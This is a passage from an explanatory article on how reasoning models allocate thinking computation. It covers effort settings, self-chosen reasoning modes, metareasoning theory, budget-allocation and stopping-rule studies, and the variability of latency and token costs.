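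| Effort | Deduction for 5,000 more tokens | Expected gain | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | No |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 75 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | Yes |

At low effort, the model learns to stop unless more thinking helps a lot, while at high effort it learns to continue even for a small gain. Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same effort level, so a long answer at level 100 is never compared with a short one at level 25. The gain from more thinking depends on the problem, so trace length varies between problems even at the same level.

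Raising the effort value from 25 to 100 made the finished model's output about 2.5 times as long on average. Values between the training levels give intermediate lengths. DeepSeek's public interface offers only three settings, low (50), high (75) and max (100), so "low" is in the middle of the scale. The effort value also affects how much agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns using tools such as a command line, explore and check over the whole task.

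The company Reflection trained its model Beam to adjust its effort using both a token limit and a length penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training setup in which the effort setting determines the token budget of each attempt. An attempt that uses up its budget ends immediately and gets no reward for correctness. A further deduction, proportional to length, favors the shorter of two equally correct answers. DeepSeek's rule takes away only part of the reward when an answer runs long, so Beam's should give the model a stronger incentive to finish with tokens to spare.

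Both rules apply only during training. Nothing in the finished model counts tokens and stops at a certain number, so a developer who needs a guaranteed limit still has to set a cap.

### Models that choose for themselves

A person who sets an effort level gives the model general guidance, and the model adjusts to the problem. Kassenaar and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to choose its own mode without that guidance. It must begin each response with one of three words: NoThink for an answer with little or no reasoning, Short for a brief trace, or Long for an extended one. The model generates this word as an ordinary token, with no separate program making the choice. It learns to produce the word by reinforcement learning, like the rest of the response.

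A correct answer earns a reward that depends on the mode and on L, the number of tokens after the opening word:

- NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984^L
- Short: 1.2 × 0.99994^L
- Long: 1.0 at any length

A wrong answer scores 0, and a response without an opening word loses 0.5. A correct answer of 256 tokens scores 1.25 with NoThink, 1.18 with Short and 1.00 with Long. Short starts to score highest at about 800 tokens, and Long at about 3,000. During training, NoThink answers that arrive after 1,024 tokens also count as wrong, as do Short answers after 3,000.

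Those caps came from a failed first attempt. On a puzzle that asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target, a model that could choose only "Short" or "Long" began using the same word every time within 30 to 50 training steps. The words also no longer indicated length, since "Short" responses ran to about 1,000 tokens, the same as "Long" ones. The puzzle was part of the cause. Longer thinking solved almost nothing that shorter thinking didn't, so the model had little to gain from choosing well and drifted to whichever word earned slightly more reward.

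For the three-mode version, Kassenaar and colleagues switched to competition mathematics, where difficulty varies more. They also forced the model to try every mode at the start of training and added a small correction in favor of underused modes. By the end of training, the model chose NoThink on about 20 percent of attempts, Short on 32 percent and Long on 47 percent. The next table compares the trained model with the original on three tests. MATH-500 resembles the training problems, GSM8K is easier school mathematics, and AIME is harder.

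| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, three modes | Tokens, original | Tokens, three modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,743 | 2,810 |
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 |

The three-mode model used 41 percent fewer tokens than the original on MATH-500, 76 percent fewer on GSM8K and 13 percent fewer on AIME. Kassenaar and colleagues describe its accuracy as within one to two points of the original, but it fell five points on GSM8K. Choosing between modes still helped somewhat on that benchmark, where a model trained to use only Short scored 75.6 percent with 440 tokens and the three-mode model scored 2.5 points higher with about the same number. These results come from three training runs of one small model on mathematics alone, and the caps of 1,024 and 3,000 tokens would need to change for other kinds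 of task.

Anthropic's adaptive thinking lets much larger models make a similar choice, without named modes. Claude decides for each request whether to write a trace, so Anthropic warns developers not to write software that relies on every turn starting with one. Claude can also think between tool calls. Even at the highest effort level, it can skip the trace when a follow-up request only passes on a tool's result.

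The effort level only loosely guides whether a model reasons before answering, and the wording of the prompt can also influence that choice. Adding "Please think hard before responding." makes a reasoning trace more likely, and "Answer directly without deliberating." makes one less likely. Developers can put similar instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Anthropic says the effect can depend on the exact phrasing and recommends measuring it on a sample of real requests. It considers the effort level the better tool to try first because its developers have calibrated it. A user who writes "think carefully" could presumably also change what a request costs.

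Claude receives the effort level as text in the prompt, so changing the level can affect cost. Servers usually keep a prompt cache, the stored results of processing earlier text, and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. Changing the effort level for a whole request can alter the beginning of the prompt, which makes some or all of the cache unusable. On several newer models, developers can instead insert a message that sets a new level from that point on, so the cache of the earlier text remains usable.

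### The settings that products offer

Newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra-high) and max. According to Anthropic, effort affects every token of a response, including tool calls, which become fewer and shorter at low effort. Effort has less effect on the length of the final reply. Anthropic reports that it "barely changes" this length for Claude Fable 5.2, so users who want a shorter answer would do better to ask for one.

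Anthropic now documents numerical thinking budgets as a legacy setting. On Claude Opus 4.5, which doesn't have adaptive thinking, developers can set both an effort level and a thinking budget. Long agent tasks have a separate token budget, but it is advisory. Developers can't turn off adaptive thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, but they can on Claude Haiku 5.5 at effort levels up to high. At those same levels, Claude Sonnet 5.5 offers a setting that skips the thinking trace at the start of a response.

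OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came in three sizes, each with five or six effort levels by Raschka's count. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on the kind of data work that large companies do, ran the newer GPT-6 models at effort levels up to extra-high. It also recorded which levels are actually different in other companies' models. Some models accept the name of a level they don't have and run at another one.

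| Model | Distinct levels | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | low, medium, high | extra-high runs as high |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | low, medium, high | extra-high runs as high |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | low, high, max | medium runs as high |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | low, high, maximum | medium runs as high |
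| GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | high, maximum | low and medium run as high |

Someone who sets GLM 5.3 Flash to low to save money therefore gets the same computation as at high. Even when two models use the same names for their levels, the levels may not match. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a comparison of settings from none to max, cautions that the names keep "their model-specific meanings". Those meanings can also change between versions of one model. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a given level produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Claude Sonnet 5. A user who leaves the setting out can also get a different level after changing versions, since Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high.

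### Several agents and several models

A system can also spend more computation by running several agents at once, which adds less waiting time than running one agent for longer. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's Ultra setting uses about the same effort as max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

DeepSeek has published more about its version, in which a lead agent can create teammates, give each a task, exchange messages with them and interrupt them. All the agents edit the same copy of the code. Training rewards success on the task, adds a bonus for delegating and communicating, and deducts for the time taken. That time is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before. Suppose the lead plans for one minute, two teammates then work side by side for ten and six minutes, and the lead spends two minutes combining the results. The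 chain takes 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 minutes, although the agents did 19 minutes of work. The calculation uses fixed speeds for reading and writing tokens, so a busy server has less effect on the reward.

DeepSeek compared teams of agents with single agents under equal time limits. On ProgramBench, a test of building whole programs, teams nearly or fully solved the task in 13.6 percent of attempts within one hour, compared with 12.8 percent for single agents. With eight hours, the figures were 30.0 and 20.4 percent. These results are preliminary and cover only the best configurations of each kind. A team can also use more computation in the same time because its agents generate tokens in parallel. The results therefore support using teams to meet a deadline, but they don't show that teams use tokens more efficiently.

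Routing requests to larger or smaller models also changes the amount of computation. GitHub's automatic mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Auto pick a model for a request before that model generates anything. If a request looks simple but turns out to be hard, a small model may already be working on it. The opening word in Kassenaar and colleagues' system is chosen equally early, but by the same network that does the task. A model with adaptive thinking can adjust later, by extending its trace when a first attempt fails or starting to think after a tool returns an unexpected result.

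## How well do systems judge how much computation a task needs?

A model that sets the length of its reasoning trace in effect estimates whether more thinking would improve the answer enough to justify the extra tokens. Checking those estimates requires a standard for the right amount of computation, and researchers had one long before reasoning models existed.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald set out the standard in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). A further computation is worth doing as long as the improvement it is expected to bring outweighs the resources it uses, usually time or energy. This net benefit is called the value of computation. When no available computation has a positive value, the system should stop computing and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to language models.

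The value of a computation includes the value of the later computations that it makes worthwhile. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, show that a rule that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early. In one of their examples, a program must choose between option A, which succeeds half the time, and option B, which is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. The program can simulate B before choosing. Suppose that a success is worth 1 and each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005. After one failed simulation, B's estimated success rate is 4/9. A success on the next simulation would only bring B level with A, at 1/2, so the rule stops. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 2/9, would raise the estimate to 5/9, which is 1/18 better than A. Trying for them, and stopping if the first simulation fails, gains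 0.012 on average, which is more than the average reduction of about 0.007 from the extra simulations.

With these numbers, the best rule is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but about 2 percent of runs need more than ten. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations under the best rule can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, but a single run may have no upper limit, as in this example. So even a system that judged the value of computation perfectly could use an unpredictable amount of computation on individual tasks.

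### Sharing a budget among tasks

When several tasks share a budget, the tokens spent on one are no longer available for the others. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as maximizing average accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. Their solution puts one price, λ, on computation for all tasks. Each task then gets the amount b that maximizes

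accuracy with b − λ × cost of b

Suppose an easy question and a hard one share 4,000 tokens. The table gives the probability of a correct answer at three lengths, and that probability minus 0.10 per 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Easy question | Hard question | Easy, after the charge | Hard, after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
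| 3,000 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

An equal split gives 0.92 + 0.45 = 1.37 correct answers on average. If each additional 1,000 tokens must raise that average by at least 0.10, the easy question gets 1,000 tokens and the hard one gets 3,000. This uses the whole budget and gives 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50, the most any split can achieve. Any minimum between 0.02 and 0.15 leads to the same split, because the easy question's second 1,000 tokens add only 0.02 while the hard question's third 1,000 add 0.15.

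The hard question gets the extra tokens because they raise its score. If it scored 0.20 at every length, it would still be hard, but the best split would give the extra tokens to the easy question.

Raising the price never increases the total number of tokens used, so software can find the right price by repeatedly halving the range it must lie in. But the total changes in steps. In the example, it is 4,000 tokens at a price just above 0.02 and 5,000 at a price just below, so no price gives exactly 4,500. Zhai and colleagues therefore choose at random between the allocations on either side of the step. The average total then matches the budget, but the amount for a given question can depend on chance.

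DeepSeek's training rule penalizes each token by a different amount at each effort level. It is based on similar reasoning, applied to one task at a time. How well models divide computation among several tasks is a separate question.

### Reasoning models taking an exam

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model received all the questions at once, with their point values and one token budget for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. Three of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, two were smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Fan and colleagues used 50 exams of each length, and varied the order and point values while keeping the questions the same.

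They used the labels Q1, Q2 and so on to divide each trace into passages, and counted the tokens spent on each question. The next table shows rank correlations, averaged over the models. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The correlations for position are corrected for difficulty, and vice versa.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
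|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on the later ones, especially in long exams. Point values had almost no effect. Harder questions got more tokens, but this tendency weakened as the token budget got tighter. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that the models react to difficulty once they are working on a question and don't plan for it. If they planned, the correlation between difficulty and token use should have stayed the same or grown as the budget tightened.

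The models made no real attempt at many questions. Fan and colleagues counted a question as attempted if a model used at least 200 tokens on it or discussed it in two separate passages. The five smaller models attempted 80 percent of the questions in the short exams but only 40 percent in the long ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted an average of 4.5 questions in a ten-question exam and 4.7 in a twenty-question one.

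To find out whether the models chose the right questions, Fan and colleagues had them solve each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points per token used, counting any question the model got wrong as zero. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 percent of the attempted questions were among the best by this ranking, exactly what random choice would give, while 76 percent were among the earliest in the exam. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong when solving them separately.

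Answering questions in the order given does little harm if the easy, valuable ones come first. When Fan and colleagues put hard questions worth few points first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked largely in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points. The smaller models mostly scored about the same either way.

In the long exams, a prompt telling the models to plan their token use raised the share of questions that the five smaller models attempted from 40 to 54 percent. A hint that they could skip questions helped less, and a hint to recheck answers didn't help. The planning prompt spread tokens more evenly but hardly changed which questions the models chose. For the smaller models, the correlation between the order in which they worked on questions and the questions' positions in the exam fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, and the correlation between tokens used and point value fell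 from 0.16 to 0.08. With the planning prompt, DeepSeek-V4 Pro attempted slightly fewer questions and followed the given order more closely.

As a simple alternative, Fan and colleagues divided the budget equally and ran each question separately with its share of the tokens. In five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. In twenty-question exams, all seven models scored lower when they did so, by 5.0 points on average. Some of this difference may not come from how the tokens were divided, because separate prompts also remove any distraction from the other questions.

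The models may also fail partly because they lose track of the budget. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues tested could not reliably count its own tokens, and the exam prompt gave only the total budget. But that can't explain why point values had so little effect, since they were printed next to the questions. The result also holds outside mathematics. On exams about what short Python programs return, four of the models followed the given order almost perfectly (correlation 0.99).

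### Planning before any work begins

No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google took these exams, though OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the mathematics answers. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models, including the smaller models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of the three companies' largest models.

In this test, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta first recorded whether a model solved each problem and how many tokens it used. They then showed the model about 30 of the problems together, with a budget of half the total tokens it had used on them. The model had to commit to a plan listing which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. Software scored the plan against the recorded results, on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches the best possible plan. For example, if a random order solves 8 problems and the best plan solves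 13, a plan that solves 8.5 scores 0.10.

When the token allotments were only advisory and each problem used its recorded amount, the mean score was 0.10. When the allotments were binding, and a problem earned nothing if its allotment was below the recorded amount, the mean fell to −0.60, equivalent to 5 problems in the example. The models were therefore slightly better than chance at choosing and ordering problems but very poor at predicting how many tokens each would take.

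The binding test is harsh on the models because its random baseline faced no binding allotments, and because a model that knew its limit might have solved a problem in fewer tokens than before. Still, the models could have done much better with the same budgets. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each model's choice and order of problems but gave every problem an equal share, they recovered 57 percent of the gap between the two scores. Giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20 percent recovered 89 percent. Reasoning modes generally made models more accurate at solving the problems but did not consistently improve their plans.

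### Looped models on tasks of known difficulty

Nobody knows exactly how much computation a token of ordinary text needs, so it is hard to tell whether a looped model allocates its loops well. Moosa and colleagues therefore trained looped models on artificial tasks whose difficulty they could calculate. One task was to evaluate an arithmetic expression with 3 to 16 operations, each of which adds one step of work. Another was to list everything a given item depends on in a network of 3 to 30 items. Training penalized extra loops but gave the models no information about difficulty.

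Both kinds of gate, the one that sets the number of loops beforehand and the one that decides after each loop, learned to use more loops on larger problems. Moosa and colleagues also tested an artificial language in which difficulty varies from token to token. They measured difficulty by the work a standard parsing program does at each token and by how many possible readings the token adds. These measures correlated with the number of loops at 0.62 to 0.67 for the gate that decides beforehand and at 0.46 to 0.49 for the gate that decides after each loop.

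On the dependency task, the early gate's choices mainly reflected how many connections an item had, a visible feature that tends to go with difficulty. The later gate's choices more closely followed the progress of the search, such as how deep it had gone.

On a collection of standard algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, the models ran more loops as the input grew, but their accuracy dropped sharply at input sizes missing from training, even sizes between two they had seen. The extra loops therefore did not show that the models had learned a general method, though an operator could easily take them as a sign that the model was handling the larger problem properly.

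The match between computation and difficulty also disappeared on word problems. Moosa and colleagues added the gates to a looped version of the language model Llama and trained it further on mathematical text. They tested it on school mathematics problems in their basic form and with one or two extra clauses.

| Version | Accuracy, always 8 loops | Accuracy, early gate | Loops, early gate | Accuracy, later gate | Loops, later gate |
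|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Neither gate used more loops on the harder versions, though accuracy fell by about 40 points. Judged by the value of computation, this isn't necessarily a mistake, because a few more loops would probably have gained little. The model that always ran eight loops did no better than the early gate on the hardest version. This test can't show whether the gates failed to detect the difficulty or learned that extra loops don't help with it.

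### Training a policy to allocate computation

An operator can train a separate program to set the amount of computation instead of relying on the model's own judgment. Zhai and colleagues did this for systems that generate 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to a question and take a majority vote. They collected 48 answers from a model to each of 200 competition mathematics questions and used them to estimate the accuracy at each number of answers. For each question, they chose the number that best balanced accuracy against computation, with λ as the weight on computation. They then trained a small classifier to predict that choice from 16 features of the question, such as its length, the numbers in it and a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

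With DeepSeek-V3 and an average budget of three answers per question, the classifier reached 57.5 percent accuracy using an average of 2.73 answers. The best allocation reached 58.6 percent. Zhai and colleagues report a gain of 5.8 points over a fixed number of answers, but the fixed system used only two answers per question because three wasn't one of the options. A fairer comparison is a random allocation that averaged 2.98 answers and scored 53.4 percent, 4.1 points below the classifier.

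Even with this budget, the best allocation had the model answer 69 percent of the questions only once. Some of these were easy enough to need only one answer, and others were so hard that voting among more answers wouldn't help. Most of the extra answers went to questions of medium difficulty, where the model was right often enough for voting to make a difference. A system that generated more answers for harder questions would waste much of its budget on the hardest ones.

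The best allocation partly reflects luck. Forty-eight answers make only three groups of 16, so the estimated accuracy with 16 votes rests on three results per question. Choosing the number of votes with the highest estimated accuracy will sometimes mean choosing one that scored well by chance.

The classifier's choices matched the best allocation for 91 to 99 percent of questions in the main results. When Zhai and colleagues pooled the data from three models and tested on ten random splits, the match was 82 percent, only modestly better than the roughly 75 percent for a classifier that always made the same choice. Accuracy is a better measure of the classifier's usefulness. In the pooled test, the trained classifier came within two points of the best allocation's accuracy, while the one that always made the same choice fell seven points short.

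Mistakes also affect the budget. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the classifier is wrong on a share ε of questions, the average cost can exceed the budget by at most

ε × (largest amount − smallest amount)

If the classifier misjudges 18 percent of questions and each question gets between 1 and 16 answers, its mistakes can add at most 0.18 × 15 = 2.7 answers per question on average. That could nearly double a budget of three answers per question, but in the tests the classifier stayed below its budgets.

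### Stopping rules with a statistical guarantee

Unlike such a classifier, a stopping rule can use information that emerges while the model works. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) use software that interrupts the model after each paragraph of reasoning, prompts it for a final answer and measures its confidence in that answer, for example by the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. The rule then compares this confidence with two thresholds.

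If confidence reaches the upper threshold, the model stops and gives its answer. The model also stops if confidence falls below the lower threshold, because it is then unlikely to solve the question. The lower threshold typically rises as the trace gets longer, so the model must become more confident to continue. For example, if the lower threshold is 0.2 after 2,000 tokens and 0.5 after 8,000, a trace with a confidence of 0.3 may continue at 2,000 tokens but must stop at 8,000.

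Each threshold can cause a different kind of error. Stopping at the upper threshold with a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. Stopping at the lower threshold counts as an error equal to the share of the remaining checks at which the model's answer would have been right. If ten checks remain and the answer would have been right at four of them, the error is 0.4. Giving up just before the model settles on the right answer therefore counts as a larger error than missing a brief correct guess.

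The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the highest acceptable average error, in place of a confidence level whose meaning differs from model to model. To find a suitable threshold, the software tries candidates on a validation set, a collection of questions with known answers. It uses the simplest version of CALM's test, rearranged here to show the safety margin, and accepts a candidate only if

measured error + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) ≤ ε

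Here n is the number of validation questions and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 50 questions and δ at 0.1, the added margin is 0.15, so a tolerance of 0.20 requires a measured error of at most 0.05. The software picks the accepted candidate that wastes the fewest reasoning steps.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average error is no higher than ε. Like CALM's guarantee for early exit, it covers the average over many inputs, not any single input. It also doesn't fix the number of tokens, since one trace may reach a threshold after two paragraphs and another after fifty.

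Wang and colleagues tested the procedure with the model Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 AIME questions, using 40 random splits with 50 validation questions each. The error on new questions consistently stayed below the tolerance when they added the margin, but often exceeded it when they did not.

The lower threshold saved the most when many questions were too hard for the model. In sets where the model could solve half or a quarter of the questions, the upper threshold alone saved little, because many traces never reached it and ran to the token limit. Adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Such a rule could have reduced the waste in the exam study, where about a third of the tokens went to questions the model couldn't solve.

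The proof assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the validation set and that the average error only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The formula also holds only for a single candidate fixed in advance. Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, and the strict correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 50 questions, this would raise the margin from 0.15 to 0.26. Wang and colleagues used the uncorrected formula in their experiments and relied on results from new questions to check it.

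The lower threshold can also undermine the upper one's guarantee. Suppose the upper threshold alone gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 20 percent. If the lower threshold stops 40 of the questions that would have been answered correctly but only 2 of those that would have been answered wrongly, 40 right and 18 wrong answers remain, and the error rate rises to 31 percent. Wang and colleagues expect this only when new questions differ greatly from the validation set.

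They tested two such differences, in subject and in trace length. When they set the thresholds on mathematics questions and applied them to science questions, or the reverse, the error stayed within the tolerance. Thresholds set on questions with short traces worked less well on questions with long ones. This mainly affected the lower threshold, because its schedule depends on the usual trace length. An operator whose users begin to ask questions that produce longer traces would therefore need a new validation set, even if the subject stayed the same.

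## Can the waiting time and cost of a request be known in advance?

Traces vary in length even with a stopping rule, and whoever sends the request waits for the tokens and usually pays for them.

### What a wait consists of

For a model that answers without using tools,

latency = queueing + reading the prompt + (thinking tokens + answer tokens) ÷ serving speed

An agent faces these delays at every step and also waits for its tools. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses nearly the same formula but replaces the first two terms with the time to the first token. Suppose an agent's request queues for half a second, the server reads the prompt in one second, the model writes 800 tokens at 80 per second, and a test program then runs for 20 seconds. The step takes 31.5 seconds, and doubling the serving speed to 160 tokens per second would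 save only five seconds.

Queueing time depends on other people's requests. In the measurements of *JS$^2$* (2026), generating tokens took most of the model's time on a quiet server, but queueing became the larger part as more requests arrived at once. Reading the prompt usually takes less time, and accounted for 1.4 to 9 percent of the model's time in the agents that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) examined. Serving speed varies with the size of the batch and the length of the context. It can also vary with the text if the server uses speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and speeds up generation most when the text is predictable.

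*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The table shows how long the agents took to respond to a request.

| | Median | Mean | Slowest 10% exceed | Slowest 1% exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Model generating | 29 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 14 minutes |
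| Tools running | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 34 minutes |

Tools took about 60 percent of all response time, although in the median request they took almost none. Calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of tool calls but 85 percent of tool time. The same command tool can list a folder in milliseconds or run a test suite for many minutes, so the wait is hard to predict from the tool's name. Generation speed also varied. The median step produced 47 tokens per second with Claude and 34 with Codex, counting the delay before the first token. For both, the standard deviation was more than half the mean.

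Other kinds of agent divide their time differently. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten applications, and in five of them tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. The slowest component also changed between requests to the same application, so an average breakdown is a poor guide to any single wait. On a web-browsing test in *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took at least 70 seconds.

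### Repeating the same request

The number of output tokens varies even when the prompt, model and server are fixed. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On average, the 90th-percentile answer was 4.6 times as long as the median answer to the same prompt, and the 99th-percentile answer was 10.8 times as long.

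A model ends its answer by drawing an end token, and the probability of drawing it depends on what the model has written so far. If the model happens to begin a long structured list, it becomes very unlikely to stop early. On school mathematics problems, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that traces starting with "Okay" or "Alright" were substantially longer than those starting with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced each opening on the same questions, so the opening itself affects the length.

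Reasoning models also vary from run to run on the same question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran each of 60 competition mathematics questions six times on three models. The longest trace for a question had on average 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest, and at most 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation averaged 29 percent of the mean, so even a perfect forecast of each question's average would be off by roughly that much on a single run.

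*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents across four runs of each of 500 tasks on eight models. The most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but sometimes used as many as 30 times more. The extra tokens often didn't improve the results. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

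### Predicting length from the prompt

Servers can schedule work better if they know which requests will be long, so researchers have built programs that predict length before generation starts. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, trained a small network to predict length from the served model's internal state at the end of the prompt. On the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B, its predictions missed a prompt's median length by 57 tokens on average, compared with 132 for guessing the same length every time. Individual answers differed from that median by about 43 tokens, an error that no prediction from the prompt can remove. The predictor did best on mathematics, where its error was no larger than this random variation, but on open-ended chat it was twice as large.

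*Length Value Model* (2026) reports that larger predictors came within 10 percent of the average length on mathematics, 15 percent on code and 17 percent on general instructions. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the error was 27 percent when the predictor read only the prompt and 15 percent when it could also read the answer so far. These percentages refer to an average over 64 answers, so a user who sends the prompt once also faces random variation in length.

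Prediction works less well for models that think at length. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of a query from the five most similar past queries. This explained 54 percent of the variation in cost for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended thinking, but 10 percent for GPT-5.2 and almost none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompt length was nearly useless for predicting cost.

Agents also predict their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and estimate its token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, which corresponds to about 15 percent of the variation, and every model tended to guess too low. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used under 6 percent as many. Experts' ratings of difficulty helped only a little, with a rank correlation of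 0.32 with token use. Such estimates may be good enough to flag a task as probably expensive, but not to quote a price for it.

### List prices and actual costs

Providers publish a price per token, but a model with a lower price can still cost more to use if it needs many more tokens. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared the costs of every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 22 percent, the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78 percent below GPT-5.2's, yet it cost 22 percent more over all the tasks. On one mathematics problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Leaving thinking tokens out of the calculation eliminated 70 percent of the cases in which the model with the lower list price cost more.

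The largest reversal, a factor of 28, is less informative because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 running without extended thinking. Between two thinking models, the largest gap was a factor of 6.2. The study also ran each model at only one setting and compared costs without adjusting for accuracy. According to Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, a later version covers 336 comparisons and finds reversals in about one in three.

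*OckBench* (2025) found the same pattern, which it calls an "overthinking tax" on models that look cheap by size or price per token. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* also found that models with downloadable weights used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes cancelled out their lower prices.

Moon measured how much the cost of a call varies when the model stays the same. The next table shows the cost, in US cents, of answering a problem from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition at each model's default effort level.

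| Model | Correct | Median | Mean | Most expensive 5% exceed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 4.1 | 7.0 | 24.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 10.5 | 21.6 | 72.7 | 198.9 |

Part of this spread comes from differences between the 30 problems. Still, someone who used the median cost to budget for 1,000 such calls to Claude Fable 5 would set aside $105 and should expect to pay about $216.

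Moon also ran Claude Sonnet 5 with the effort level set to high. Anthropic documents high as the default, so this should have changed nothing, but the average call cost 1.0 cent more than when the level was left unset (95 percent interval 0.2 to 2.0), with no detectable difference in accuracy. The median costs were almost equal, so the gap came mainly from the expensive calls. With only 30 problems, it is hard to tell whether the two requests behave differently.

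For single questions, thinking makes up most of the cost. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), it accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of the cost of runs with reasoning turned on. In agents, reading usually costs more than thinking, because every step sends the whole conversation back to the model. Zhu and colleagues estimate that all output, including thinking, accounted for 11 percent of the cost of their coding sessions, while rereading stored context accounted for 60 percent.

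An agent's bill can depend on how quickly the user replies. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for recent Claude Opus models, rereading 126,000 tokens from the prompt cache costs about 6 cents. If the user is away so long that the server deletes the cached results, processing and storing the same text again costs about 79 cents.

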